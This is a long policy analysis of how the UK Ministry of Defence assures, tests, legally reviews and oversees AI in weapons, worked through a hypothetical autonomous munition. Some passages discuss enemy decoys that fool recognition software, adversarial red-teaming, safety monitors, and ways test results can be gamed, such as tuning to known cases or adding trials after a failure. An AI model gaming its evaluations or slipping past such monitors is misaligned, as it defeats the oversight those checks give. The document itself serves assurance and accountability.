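Suppose the firm that supplies the munition's recognition model permits its use in weapons only if a person approves each attack. Mode A would meet this condition, but mode B would not. The project team can negotiate or choose another model if it learns this from the bids, but if it finds out two years later, the army may already have trained its units and written its plans around mode B.

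A supplier's right to suspend the service is more dangerous in a weapon than in office software. If the supplier could switch the model off remotely, a company employee, or an enemy who broke into the company's network, might disable munitions during a battle. The contract should forbid any remote switch-off and require notice before the supplier withdraws support. It should also name people on both sides who will settle disputes within days. These terms would protect military operations without ignoring the supplier's concerns, some of which the ministry should share. The ministry needs most of the logs a supplier wants to detect misuse for its own monitoring, and a company engineer may spot misuse that nobody in the army has reported.

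### The review led by Palantir

While the ministry was negotiating with suppliers, it was also asking them how to change its buying rules. Amin and Geoghegan (2026) published documents about one review in *Revealed* in October 2026, after freedom of information requests. In September 2025, the ministry had asked Palantir and five other members of the Defence Industrial Joint Council, where officials meet major suppliers, how it could buy software faster. Palantir led the work, and Louis Mosley, the head of its UK business, presented the 23-page report, "The Need for Speed", to Pollard and senior procurement officials in February 2026.

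The report criticised "too much paperwork" and "too many unessential veto points". Its 35 recommendations included scrutinising investments more lightly, letting less senior officials approve deals, and allowing proven contracts to be expanded without new competitions. The ministry rejected only one outright. By May, officials recorded "significant progress" and said they had delivered many of the others, though Amin and Geoghegan do not list them. Mosley welcomed the ministry's response, according to the minutes of that month's meeting.

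Critics objected mainly to the choice of reviewer. Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption agreed that defence procurement needed to be faster, but argued that the ministry should have asked independent experts and that some of the proposals could favour established suppliers. She called for the National Audit Office to examine how the ministry handles conflicts of interest. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, was "surprised and concerned". The ministry had already faced questions about its links with Palantir. openDemocracy's *The great Ministry of Defence to Palantir pipeline* (2026) reports that Palantir hired four former ministry officials in 2025, including the director of industrial strategy, who started nine days after he left the ministry. In March 2026, seven months before the review became public, Pollard told Parliament that the ministry had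 carried out appropriate due diligence and conflict-of-interest checks on its Palantir contracts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026).

Some of the proposals are reasonable regardless of who made them. A procurement that takes six years will deliver AI that is long out of date, and some approvals do not make a weapon safer. But a supplier is badly placed to judge which veto points are inessential, because the ones that slow a sale include checks on its own product. The advice on proven contracts is the riskiest for a weapon. A munition's success in mode A over open country is very little evidence of how it will perform in mode B near a town. The ministry could drop the second competition and keep the second set of tests, provided that the officials who approve the larger order know that these are separate decisions.

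## Producing and judging the assurance evidence

The UK Ministry of Defence requires the risk owner, the person who answers for a risk, to decide whether the evidence for the munition is good enough before the army can use it. The ministry also requires confidence in an AI system to match the reliance people place on it, so a munition that attacks unaided needs stronger evidence than a program that sorts spare parts. Because the ministry provides no scale of dependability, the team has to work out for itself how much evidence mode B needs.

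Civilian guidance has a similar gap. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) reviews 37 UK and EU documents on assuring AI in public services. The documents call for testing and oversight but leave providers and public bodies to choose many of the measures and thresholds.

### Defining where the munition works

An error rate means little without the conditions in which somebody measured it, so the team has to start with the operational design domain. For mode B, part of the domain might look like this:

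| Condition | Inside the domain | At the edge | Beyond it, with the required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Full daylight | The half hour before sunset | Night: the munition will not launch |
| Visibility | 3 km or more | Thin smoke or light rain | Thick smoke: it aborts any dive |
| Terrain | Open farmland | Orchards and farmyards | Streets: the software rejects the search area |
| Vehicles | Listed armoured types and common farm vehicles | Listed types under nets or with damage | Unfamiliar objects: no attack |
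| Interference | Radio link jammed, satellite navigation working | Position drifts by up to 50 metres | No reliable position: it aborts and disarms |

The UK Ministry of Defence requires the team to test the software across the whole domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. The ministry accepts that no AI will be free of mistakes, so the team estimates how often the software makes them within the domain. The team must also show that the munition does something harmless outside the domain.

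The tests outside the domain are harder to design because the munition first has to detect that it has left the domain. Recognition software trained without images of fairground rides may label one "tank, 94%" instead of reporting low confidence. The tests should therefore include objects that nobody thought of during training, chosen by people who did not build the software.

If the supplier tested the software on a large computer in a laboratory, the team must also analyse how the munition's own hardware differs. A small onboard processor may need a compressed version of the model, which can make mistakes that the original did not.

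### Keeping the data apart

JSP 936 requires three separate datasets. Developers use training data to build the model and test data to judge when it has learned enough. An independent team then uses verification data to check the result. Many machine-learning engineers call the second set "validation" data and the third "test" data, so the contract should define the terms.

The sets are kept separate because software can do well on pictures it has effectively seen before. Suppose the supplier films 30 lorries on one exercise and divides the frames at random among the three sets. The same lorry, in the same field on the same afternoon, will turn up in all of them. A model that has memorised the field will score well and then fail somewhere else. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends collecting verification data separately where possible. For the munition, that could mean filming different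 lorries in another region and another season.

The ministry also wants data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Accuracy covers both the labels and the sensor, so sharp photographs taken from the roadside are poor evidence about the images a small camera produces when pointing down during a dive. Completeness and balance can conflict, because complete data reflect how often things occur in the real world, while balanced data may contain extra examples of rare things.

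If one vehicle in 500 is an ambulance, a realistic test set of 2,000 vehicles contains about four. Software that mistook half of all ambulances for armoured vehicles would still have a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four correctly. The team therefore needs an additional set of several hundred ambulances, and should report that result separately from the average.

Computer-generated pictures can fill some gaps, but the ministry warns that AI may respond to features a person would not notice. If every computer-generated tank has slightly cleaner edges than a real one, the software may learn to recognise clean edges instead of tanks.

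To catch losses like the one with the haystacks, the report on an update should list every picture that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If the number of mistakes in 2,000 pictures falls from 10 to 8, the update may have corrected eight old mistakes and introduced six new ones. Each test should also include new pictures alongside the fixed set of old cases, or developers will gradually tune the software to pass a test they know.

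### Requirements that disappear into the model

Engineers normally check critical software by tracing each requirement down to the code and back. For the rule that the munition must not attack outside its search area, a high-level requirement states that the software must compare the munition's position with the area's boundary. Low-level requirements specify how often it makes this comparison and what happens near the boundary. Specific lines of code implement these requirements, and specific tests exercise those lines. An inspector can start at either end of this chain and find anything missing.

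No specific lines of code implement the rule that the software must not mistake a tractor for a tank. Training adjusts millions of weights together, and the same weights help to classify tractors, tanks and haystacks. An inspector could read every weight without learning whether the munition meets the requirement. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that traceability is often lost at the low-level stage, and gives this as a reason to record why a project with a major risk needs AI.

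To make up for the missing link, the team must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. The tractor rule, for example, might become a requirement for pictures of 40 makes of tractor, with and without trailers, from every side and at dive angles. This is weaker than tracing code because it gives evidence only about examples, not every possible input.

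A sensible designer will therefore keep as much as possible out of the trained model. Ordinary code can enforce the boundary, the time limit and the ban on switching modes. It can also act as a safety monitor, a simple program that checks a more complicated one and overrides it when it breaks a rule. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides the ministry's laboratory with template arguments for this arrangement, hazard analysis and safety requirements. A monitor can reliably stop the munition from crossing a line on a map, but it can't determine whether the vehicle inside the line is a tractor unless it contains a second recogniser, which would have the same problem.

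Two defence standards apply to this work. Defence Standard 00-056 covers the safety of the whole system, and the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) gives guidance on complying with it. Defence Standard 00-055, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), covers the software and other programmable parts within the system. The team would use 00-056 to identify a hazard, such as the munition diving at a farm lorry, and decide how far to reduce it. It would use 00-055 to show that the recognition software and the monitor are sound enough for their share of that reduction. If using AI creates a new hazard, the team must report it to the people managing the safety of the system.

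JSP 936 calls 00-055 the primary standard for software, but notes that machine learning is the only kind of AI that 00-055 addresses. A team that used another kind, such as a planner built from hand-written rules, might have to develop extra criteria. The ministry also prefers civil standards where they fit. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies a standard for AI in road vehicles to a car's object detector. The munition's software does much the same job, so the team could borrow a good deal from this example. It would have to add its own treatment of targets disguised to fool the detector, which are rare on roads.

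### How many trials are enough

Suppose the team wants evidence that the software mistakes fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. Each trial shows it one civilian vehicle, and a failure is a wrong label. The arithmetic behind the 300 recalls in the sample contract gives the number of trials. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The team wants that chance to be no more than 5%:

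0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

After 299 trials without a failure, the team can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Software with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. The 95% is not the probability that the software is good, which also depends on how many bad models reach the test.

If the plan allows one failure, the chance of either no failure or one has to be 5% or less:

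0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 473, so a single failure raises the number of trials by more than half. Stricter targets cost far more:

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

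The team has to choose its test plan before it starts. Suppose it runs 299 trials, sees one failure, and then adds 174 more, hoping to reach 473 without a second. Software with a true failure rate of 1% then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Retraining the software on the same pictures to correct the failure, then testing it on them again, would be worse, because the pictures would no longer be independent of the training.

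A supplier has reason to dislike the 299-trial test, because software with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would pass only about 22% of the time. To have a three in four chance of passing, the software would need a failure rate of about 0.1%. A larger test that allows a few failures is fairer to good software, and pictures are cheap enough to make that practical, but flights are not. At an illustrative £20,000 each, 299 flights would cost about £6 million, so the team would probably test recognition on recorded pictures and use fewer flights to check that those pictures are realistic.

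Even a proven 1% failure rate may be too high. If the munition passes 20 civilian vehicles on a flight and its errors are independent, it has an 18% chance of mislabelling at least one. Bringing that chance below 1% would require a failure rate of about 0.05% per vehicle, and the team would need nearly 6,000 trials without a failure to show it. To apply "confidence in proportion to risk", the team has to consider the risk over the whole flight, and how many people might be near each vehicle, before setting an acceptable failure rate for the software.

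### Jamming, decoys and new terrain

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future encounters, and that the failure rate stays the same. All of these assumptions tend to fail in war.

Even at the test site, results can fail to be independent if several pictures show the same object. If 300 pictures show ten lorries 30 times each, and the software is either right every time or wrong every time about a given lorry, the team has only ten independent trials. Ten successes only rule out failure rates above about 26%.

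Jamming can make failures happen together. Suppose an enemy disrupts satellite navigation over the search area and ten munitions all drift 600 metres the same way. The 500-metre no-attack strip beside the houses would no longer protect the houses from any of them. The commander could not foresee this from the recognition software's tested failure rate, even if that rate were accurate.

Decoys change how often the software fails. In a test, an odd pattern of canvas and wire might turn up once in 1,000 pictures, and 300 trials would have about a 74% chance of missing it. An enemy who discovers that the pattern attracts munitions can put it on a hundred decoy frames by the end of the week, including some beside a farmhouse. The team measured the failure rate when nobody was trying to fool the software, so the result doesn't show how often it will fail when an enemy chooses what it sees.

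New terrain makes the sample unrepresentative. Suppose 270 of 300 successful trials took place in summer fields and 30 in snow. The overall result supports a failure rate below 1%, but the 30 trials in snow only rule out rates above about 9.5%. A commander who launches in snow needs the 9.5% figure. To support the 1% claim separately for three kinds of terrain, two kinds of light, and vehicles with and without camouflage, the team would need 299 trials without a failure in each of 12 combinations, or 3,588 in all.

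Running more trials helps test the software against terrain but does little to test it against an enemy. For decoys, the team should pay skilled people to try to fool the software and record which tricks worked and what they cost. A risk owner can use the resulting list of weaknesses to shorten the search or require a fresh reconnaissance flight. The UK Ministry of Defence requires assurance of a system's behaviour wherever it may reasonably be expected to leave its domain, and names hostile action as a likely cause.

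The munition produces the same output from the same picture unless someone changes its software, but some newer systems may not. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) covers AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. It identifies several assumptions of ordinary testing that these agents put in doubt, including that behaviour is repeatable, objectives stay stable and old evidence remains current. For an agent that helps a headquarters plan attacks, 299 successes last month might be weak evidence of how it will perform tomorrow, even if the enemy does nothing new.

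### No riskier than the person it replaces

In paragraph 208 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence lets a team argue that AI is no riskier than the technology or human decision it replaces. It would be odd to reject software for errors that people make more often. The paragraph gives the example of route planning, where a computer's plans should carry no more risk of failure than a person's. Paragraph 77 mentions a related principle, "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE), which may be appropriate if the existing performance targets are acceptable.

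The argument works well when people already do the job badly. If tired soldiers misidentify 3% of vehicles and the software misidentifies 1%, requiring near-perfect software would leave the job with the soldiers, who make more errors. The ministry also accepts that some systems can tolerate some wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable. For example, a navigation system may recover from one bad reading.

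If the army already uses the munition in mode A, mode B should be compared with the operator and the software working together. Suppose the software mislabels 1% of civilian vehicles and the operator catches nine in ten of these errors. Mode A then wrongly attacks 0.1% of the civilian vehicles it meets. To match that rate without the operator, the software in mode B would have to make a tenth as many errors, and the team would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show this, instead of 299.

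Measuring the human baseline is at least as hard as measuring the software. Armies do not have complete records of mistaken attacks, and operators in a trial know that nobody will die. Results also depend on which operators the team picks, since a rested instructor with a clear screen will outperform a recruit at the end of a night shift. Small samples make the estimate less certain. If operators make six errors in 300 decisions, their measured error rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. A team that wanted its software to pass could use the top of that range as the baseline and accept about six times the error rate that the bottom would allow.

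The word "globally" also allows risk to be concentrated on one group. Suppose operators would wrongly attack ten vehicles in 10,000, spread across many types, while the software would wrongly attack eight, all combine harvesters. Using the software would reduce the total but place all of the risk on farmers at harvest time. A software error also repeats across every munition with the same software, whereas one operator's misjudgement usually stays with that operator. Finally, comparing labels leaves out the other things an operator does, such as noticing a child or a white flag.

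Attackers must take all feasible precautions whether or not a person would have made the same error, so equivalence with human performance should not be treated as a legal defence. The argument is most useful for setting a minimum standard, under which software that does worse than a properly measured human team should not replace that team.

### Testing the operator and the munition together

The risk owner can't tell from these figures whether the operator in mode A can stop a bad attack. Even if the recogniser passes its 299 trials and the recall signal works 300 times in a row, the operator may not notice the farmer in time to press the button. The automation-bias experiments described earlier suggest that people miss the software's mistakes, but those experiments used still pictures of aircraft, so the risk owner can't take a figure for this munition from them.

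A useful trial would test the whole arrangement in a field. Thirty operators from the units that will use the munition each work a full shift with two recoverable munitions without warheads. Tanks, tractors and lorries move around the search area. Trial staff stage ten dangerous events for each operator, such as a false "tank" label on a lorry or a dummy that rolls out from behind a barn during a dive. Operators do not know how many events to expect or when. The trial needs long quiet periods, because people who see a problem every two minutes stay more alert than they would in service.

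The staff should measure time as well as accuracy. Suppose a dive lasts 12 seconds and recall stops working three seconds before impact. If the dummy appears four seconds into the dive, five seconds remain for a recall. If the operator reacts in three seconds and the link takes one, the recall arrives with a second to spare. But an average reaction time alone wouldn't show how many operators are too slow. Even if the average is three seconds, one recall in five arrives too late if one operator in five takes more than four seconds to react.

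Averages can also hide poor performance by individual operators. Suppose a trial gives 30 operators ten events each, for 300 results. If 27 operators catch everything and three miss half of their events, the overall miss rate is only 5%, yet the army would be sending out three people who fail half of the time. The team would therefore learn more from testing more operators than from giving the same operators more events.

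The team should also run the same events with operators who do not see the software's labels, and with the software alone. If operators who see the labels approve nearly all the wrong targets that the software proposes alone, their approval is nominal. The operators who work without labels also provide a human baseline for the equivalence argument.

Trial conditions have to be unpleasant enough to be realistic. JSP 912, the Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2021), warns in its foreword that people operate equipment in "fatigue, hunger, stress and even fear". A trial can reproduce tiredness, noise and a heavy workload, but not much of the fear, so the team should leave a margin for its effects. If the trial counts as research with human participants, it must also follow JSP 536, the ministry's rules for such research.

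In mode B, the commander's forecast needs its own test, which can be run cheaply on recorded surveillance film. A commander watches the film up to the moment of launch and sets the area, the no-attack strip and the time limit. The staff then play the next five minutes and check whether any civilian came too close to a vehicle that the munition would have attacked. Many commanders can repeat this with film of many places, without launching anything. If their forecasts are often wrong, better recognition software will not make mode B acceptable.

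Trial results will also go out of date. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) argues that a safety case written during design may fall short once people use the system, because some of the case's assumptions will prove invalid. It recommends that engineers monitor those assumptions throughout the system's life. For the munition, each assumption should be specific enough to check, such as "operators handle no more than two munitions" or "recalls take less than four seconds in nine cases out of ten".

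### Who can judge the evidence

All of this work requires statisticians, test ranges, human factors specialists and people who know how to fool recognition software. *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a report by Cockburn and Farrow whose abstract is on PulseAugur, identifies eight problem areas, several of which concern this work. The report used a structured interpretive review, a close reading that groups difficulties into themes. The themes include the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, human-AI interaction and ethical considerations.

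Such a review can find gaps in the text, but not how often those gaps hold up real projects. The munition example shows why adequacy is hard to judge. The team must show performance to a level of confidence that matches the risk, but nothing in Part 1 settles whether that means 299 trials or 6,000, so an honest team and a hurried one could both claim to comply.

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on published guidance and 15 interviews with officials and companies, conducted between August and October 2025. Interviewees described "pockets of excellence" in how defence assesses safety and performance generally, but called its AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". Some considered outside firms critical because the ministry lacks the skills and resources to do all the work itself. Fifteen interviews can't establish how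 common these problems are. Companies that sell assurance also have an interest in finding a shortage of it, but officials described many of the same problems.

One official described a culture in which assurance looks like "standing still and thinking about the problem" while others run towards delivery. JSP 936 had helped to anchor discussions with the army, according to another interviewee, but needed more detail. The wider list of obstacles falls on both sides of the market:

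- Companies often cannot see the training data or learn how the military will use a system, and small firms may be unable to bear the risk of short contracts.
- Buyers may not know what evidence to request, and some lack realistic places to test.
- Neither side has a certification scheme that would distinguish a competent assessor from a poor one.

Karner and colleagues also point out that AI is difficult to test in competitions such as the AI Model Arena once it is part of a larger platform. The Arena could compare recognition models for the munition, but the operator's screen, the radio link and the dive would need a separate trial.

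An official suggested a division of labour that would suit the munition. The government would set the criteria and thresholds, suppliers and other outside firms would produce evidence on whether the system meets them, and the government would then validate the system with its own tests or another company's. For validation, the ministry could use the unseen pictures that the sample contract's inspection clause allows. It already has an Experimentation and Trials Unit, and the company QinetiQ runs tests at 16 of the ministry's sites. The arrangement would fail if the ministry left the thresholds to the supplier, or if it lacked the staff to notice that 300 pictures show only ten lorries.

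The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, across all sectors. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government launched a consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing, to build trust in AI. Until buyers have a certificate they can rely on, the munition's team could test assurance firms by giving each one a recognition model with ten planted faults, then hire one that finds most of them.

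## Clearing a system for use, supervising it and reporting on it

The test results give lawyers the evidence they need to decide whether the army may lawfully use the munition. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". In the UK, serving military lawyers conduct these legal reviews. Their team has long been part of the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the ministry's think tank at Shrivenham.

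JSP 936 barely mentions the review, but the UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to seek legal advice at the start of an AI project and at any later stage where it is relevant. Early advice is easier to act on because lawyers who see mode B on paper can still ask for software that aborts a dive when it detects people. If they first see the finished aircraft, they can only clear it, restrict it or refuse it.

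### What a legal weapon review asks

The lawyers work through a short list of questions, most of which are easy to answer for the munition:

- Does a treaty ban or restrict this kind of weapon? The munition has a single warhead and releases no bomblets, so the ban on cluster munitions does not cover it.
- Would it by its nature cause unnecessary suffering? An ordinary anti-tank warhead raises no new problem here, whoever or whatever aims it.
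- Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment? One small warhead would not.
- Can its users direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects?

The last question is the difficult one. In mode A, an operator directs the munition at one vehicle. In mode B, a commander directs it at a type of vehicle somewhere in an area, so the answer depends on how well the software recognises that type. If the software labelled one lorry in three as a tank, nobody could be said to direct the munition at anything. Breeze (2023) argues in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence* that complying with the law of armed conflict becomes harder as weapons move up the ministry's scale of autonomy.

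A review considers the weapon's normal or expected use, and lawyers can attach conditions. They might find mode B lawful against listed armoured vehicles in open country, for searches of up to five minutes. That would not make any particular attack lawful, because the commander still has to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions on the day. The ministry does not publish its reviews, so outsiders would not know the conditions.

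### When new software needs a new review

Unlike a rifle, the munition can change after passing its legal review, because its software may be updated every month. Cole and Wilkinson report that in August 2026 the UK became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. If the supplier used such data to retrain the munition monthly, reviewing every version in full would mean 12 legal reviews a year, which could overwhelm a small team of lawyers. If the lawyers reviewed only the first version, their review would soon rest on evidence about software that nobody uses any more.

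The government expects to repeat a review after a material change, but has not defined one. The lawyers could do so for each weapon by listing the facts on which their conclusion depends. For the munition, they might require a new review if an update:

- adds a mode or a type of target
- extends the operational design domain or the maximum search time
- raises the rate at which the software mislabels civilian vehicles above the figure in the review
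- removes or weakens a safeguard, such as the automatic abort

Testers should compare each new version with the one the lawyers reviewed. Suppose the reviewed version mislabels 0.05% of civilian vehicles, and each of the next ten updates adds 0.01 percentage points. The rate would triple to 0.15%, even though no single update looks important.

Software that keeps learning in the field is harder to review, because the version in use may differ from the one that lawyers examined. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a process for keeping such a system's behaviour acceptable, and recommends planning how to control the learning. For a weapon, the simplest control is to freeze the software while it is in service and do all retraining at a test centre.

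### From a cleared weapon to a permitted attack

Rules of engagement tell forces when, where and how they may use force in a particular operation. A targeting directive adds detail, such as which kinds of target a commander may attack and when a more senior officer must approve. Both can be stricter than the law, but neither can permit what the law forbids. For mode B, the successive limits might look like this (the details are invented):

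| Source of the limit | Who sets it | What remains permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Legal weapon review | Military lawyers | Attacks on listed armoured vehicles in open country, with searches of up to five minutes |
| Rules of engagement | Ministers and senior commanders | The same, but only against declared hostile forces and at least 2 km from any town |
| Targeting directive | The operation's commander | The same, but only with surveillance film less than 15 minutes old and a brigade commander's approval |
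| Mission order | The battlegroup commander | One search of three minutes, in one marked area, this afternoon |

States usually keep their actual rules secret so that enemies can't exploit them. An enemy who knew about the 2 km limit, for example, would park its tanks 1.9 km from a town.

Rules of engagement written with human observers in mind may not fit the new weapon. If they require "positive identification" of a target, for example, commanders need to know whether a label from the munition's software counts. Otherwise, each will decide alone. JSP 936 says that AI may require an assessment of its effect on rules of engagement and on who holds authority in an operation, but does not make that assessment compulsory. Australian units have a similar problem, and The Cove offers them five draft procedures for AI targeting because formal doctrine does not yet provide any.

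Armies must also decide how far down the chain of command to delegate approval. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper from a London defence think tank, recommends changing how armies delegate authority so they can target faster and on a larger scale, while keeping robust legal and ethical safeguards. Letting a company commander launch mode B would save time, but the commander may have no lawyer at hand and may not know that refugees are moving along the next road.

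### Moving the munition from open country to a town

Suppose the army has used the munition over farmland for three months when the enemy withdraws its tanks into a town. Paragraphs 58 and 177 to 181 of JSP 936 set out what has to happen in service, and the move affects every one of these duties:

| Duty | Over farmland | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Define the approved domain (177) | Daylight, open fields, listed vehicles | Streets are outside it |
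| Address operating risks in procedures (178) | Crews follow the existing launch and security drills | Crews need new drills, for example for losing sight of a vehicle behind a building |
| Monitor the surroundings at a suitable rate (179) | Fresh film before each launch, and troops on the closed roads | Constant watch, since a street can fill in seconds |
| Monitor performance (180) | An analyst checks a sample of labels each week | An analyst checks every label each day |
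| Control modifications (181) | Each update passes the fixed set of old cases | The software needs urban training pictures and new tests |
| Re-examine control and accountability (58) | The existing statement applies | The team needs a new statement |

Mode B stops at once because the software rejects a search area that contains streets. A commander could try to get around this by drawing the area over a park and a riverbank. The rules of engagement should prevent this by requiring a minimum distance from buildings.

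In Mode A, which looks safer because an operator approves each attack, the operator's job becomes much harder over the town. Over farmland, an error rate of 1% meant an 18% chance of at least one false label per flight. If the munition passes 400 civilian vehicles in the town instead of 20, the chance rises to 98%, and the operator can expect about four false reports per flight. Even these figures assume that software tested on fields performs as well among shadows, awnings and half-hidden vehicles.

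The recall signal also protects fewer people in a street than in a field. It stops working three seconds before impact, and someone running at 3 metres per second covers nine metres in that time. The operator would probably have seen that person coming across a field, but in a street the person may have just stepped out of a doorway.

The team therefore has to analyse the operator's control again and repeat the ethical risk assessment, which may mean that someone more senior has to make the decision. The lawyers considered only open country, so they have to extend their review too. Tailoring would not be a quick alternative, because it requires its own risk assessment. A commander under fire will find all this too slow. The ministry can easily foresee that tanks will hide in towns, so the team should do the urban tests before a war starts.

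### Withdrawing a system that misbehaves

Suppose the team does that work, and the ministry approves mode A for the town on condition that the software mislabels no more than 1% of civilian vehicles. In the first week, the munitions encounter 500 civilian vehicles and label 12 of them as tanks. If the true rate were 1%, the team would expect about five such errors and would see 12 or more only about 0.5% of the time, so the software almost certainly exceeds the 1% limit.

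Under paragraph 91, the army must then take the munition out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. This applies even if operators refused all 12 attacks. The approval was based on operators having to catch about five errors a week, and they may not keep catching more than twice as many.

The UK Ministry of Defence also requires that any halt be carried out safely. Munitions already in the air should fly to the disposal point and disarm. Other units with the same software have to stop as well, even if they have seen no errors. Read strictly, the paragraph would also stop flights over farmland, where the munition still performs well, though a reviewer could quickly allow those to resume.

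The directive does not specify who orders the withdrawal. The commander who needs the tanks destroyed that day would be the worst choice, so the army should name another officer in advance, give that officer the daily figures, and agree on the number of errors that triggers a halt. The analysts who produce the figures need to check approved attacks as well as refused ones, because an operator who accepts a false label leaves no refusal in the log.

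### The annual statements and the October 2025 report

The executive board of each defence organisation must send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that an auditor could check. The published directive still names that post as the recipient, but its last holder left in 2025 and the post may no longer exist.

The Ministry of Defence summarised the statements in its RAISO report of October 2025, which covers 17 organisations. The ministry describes its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage" and says organisations are still closing gaps in skills, data management and the integration of governance. All the statements mentioned the shortage of qualified and experienced staff, which the ministry calls the most significant challenge. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics,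 and a minority said they were not yet using AI.

Organisations wanted more consistent contract terms, and warned that those without enough expertise might duplicate one another's work and frustrate suppliers. The ministry recommends that working-level officers report AI incidents and pass concerns up to the RAISO, much as safety officers do. In the munition's case, such an officer could have noticed the 12 false labels before anyone at headquarters did.

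The report does not discuss individual systems. It omits how many AI projects each organisation has, how many fall into each risk rating, and whether anyone has refused or withdrawn one. The ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but readers cannot check this without figures for either. In the closing summary, the ministry promises action on "the report's recommendations", but the report contains no list of them.

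The ministry could publish more without helping an enemy. The numbers of weapons rated severe, repeated legal reviews and withdrawals would not reveal how any weapon works. JSP 936 requires new statements every year but does not require the ministry to publish a summary, so regular public reporting depends on the ministry's willingness to continue it.

### The ethics panel and its replacement

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel brought outsiders into the ministry's discussions. Drone Wars' *Military AI* (2023) reports that when the panel first met, in March 2021, the ministry intended it to be a "permanent and ongoing source of scrutiny" that met every quarter. By the end of 2025 it had met 11 times, compared with the 20 meetings expected on that schedule.

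The panel's members included some critics of the Ministry of Defence, such as Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, as well as academics and an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems. The panel helped to shape the five ethical principles and reviewed case studies. According to the ministry, it could not make decisions and was not a formal part of the ministry's governance, so it could not have stopped the munition.

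The eleventh meeting, on 3 December 2025, lasted 90 minutes and was the first since February. The Ministry of Defence records that the chief scientific adviser chaired it in place of the Director General Transformation, and that the ministry had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future. Members asked for more frequent meetings and wanted the ministry to give people better ways to disagree with a machine. The discussion also covered the "invisible" influence that software used long before an attack can have on the final decision. For the munition, such software could be a program that selects which areas to search.

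This seems to have been the panel's last meeting. In *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, Drone Wars reports that the ministry has replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, and takes the new name as a sign that ethics now matters less. The name alone is weak evidence, since the new group could include ethicists. Its membership, its powers and whether it publishes minutes will be better evidence.

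Civil government offers a stronger model. The Government Digital Service (GDS) has a Responsible AI Advisory Panel with an independent chair and 14 external members. The panel first met in March 2026. It also only advises, but an independent chair can press for a meeting when officials would rather postpone it.

### Parliament and freedom of information

Parliament can question ministers in writing or in person. In March 2024, according to the Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2024), MPs put 60 questions to a minister, the Second Permanent Secretary and a general. The Defence Committee's report of the same name followed in the 2024–25 session, and the government replied to it. Such inquiries are good at exposing general weaknesses, such as a lack of skills, but less useful for checking a particular weapon, because ministers can decline to discuss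 it on security grounds. Written questions often produce even less information. Kumaran's October 2026 answer on regulating military AI, for instance, did not mention any particular system.

Freedom of information requests have produced more specific information, including the documents on the Palantir-led procurement review. In November 2026, Thomas reported that another request had shown that the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents. JSP 936 requires any document produced with AI to state this clearly, but without a central record it is hard to tell how many staff comply.

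Requests for information work only when someone knows what to ask for, and the ministry can withhold information whose release would harm defence if secrecy better serves the public interest. Drone Wars has compiled a list of 26 British programmes that develop AI for warfare, which it believes is the first published. It says the ministry refused to give any details of three Royal Air Force programmes on the list, Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon.

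### The argument over independent scrutiny

The ministry wants to govern AI mostly through the managers, safety officers and committees it already has. Its 2025 report argues that handling risks at the lowest appropriate level balances speed with safeguards, and that AI is becoming too common to treat as a special case. The army told the ministry that governance should not be "overly bureaucratic". Ministers likewise told the Lords committee that their approach was already cautious, Computer Weekly reported.

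This argument has considerable merit. The people who run the munition's trials know far more about it than an outside academic would, and a separate AI bureaucracy might only repeat the safety team's work. The ministry also accepts that it needs outsiders to challenge it so that it avoids blind spots and complacency.

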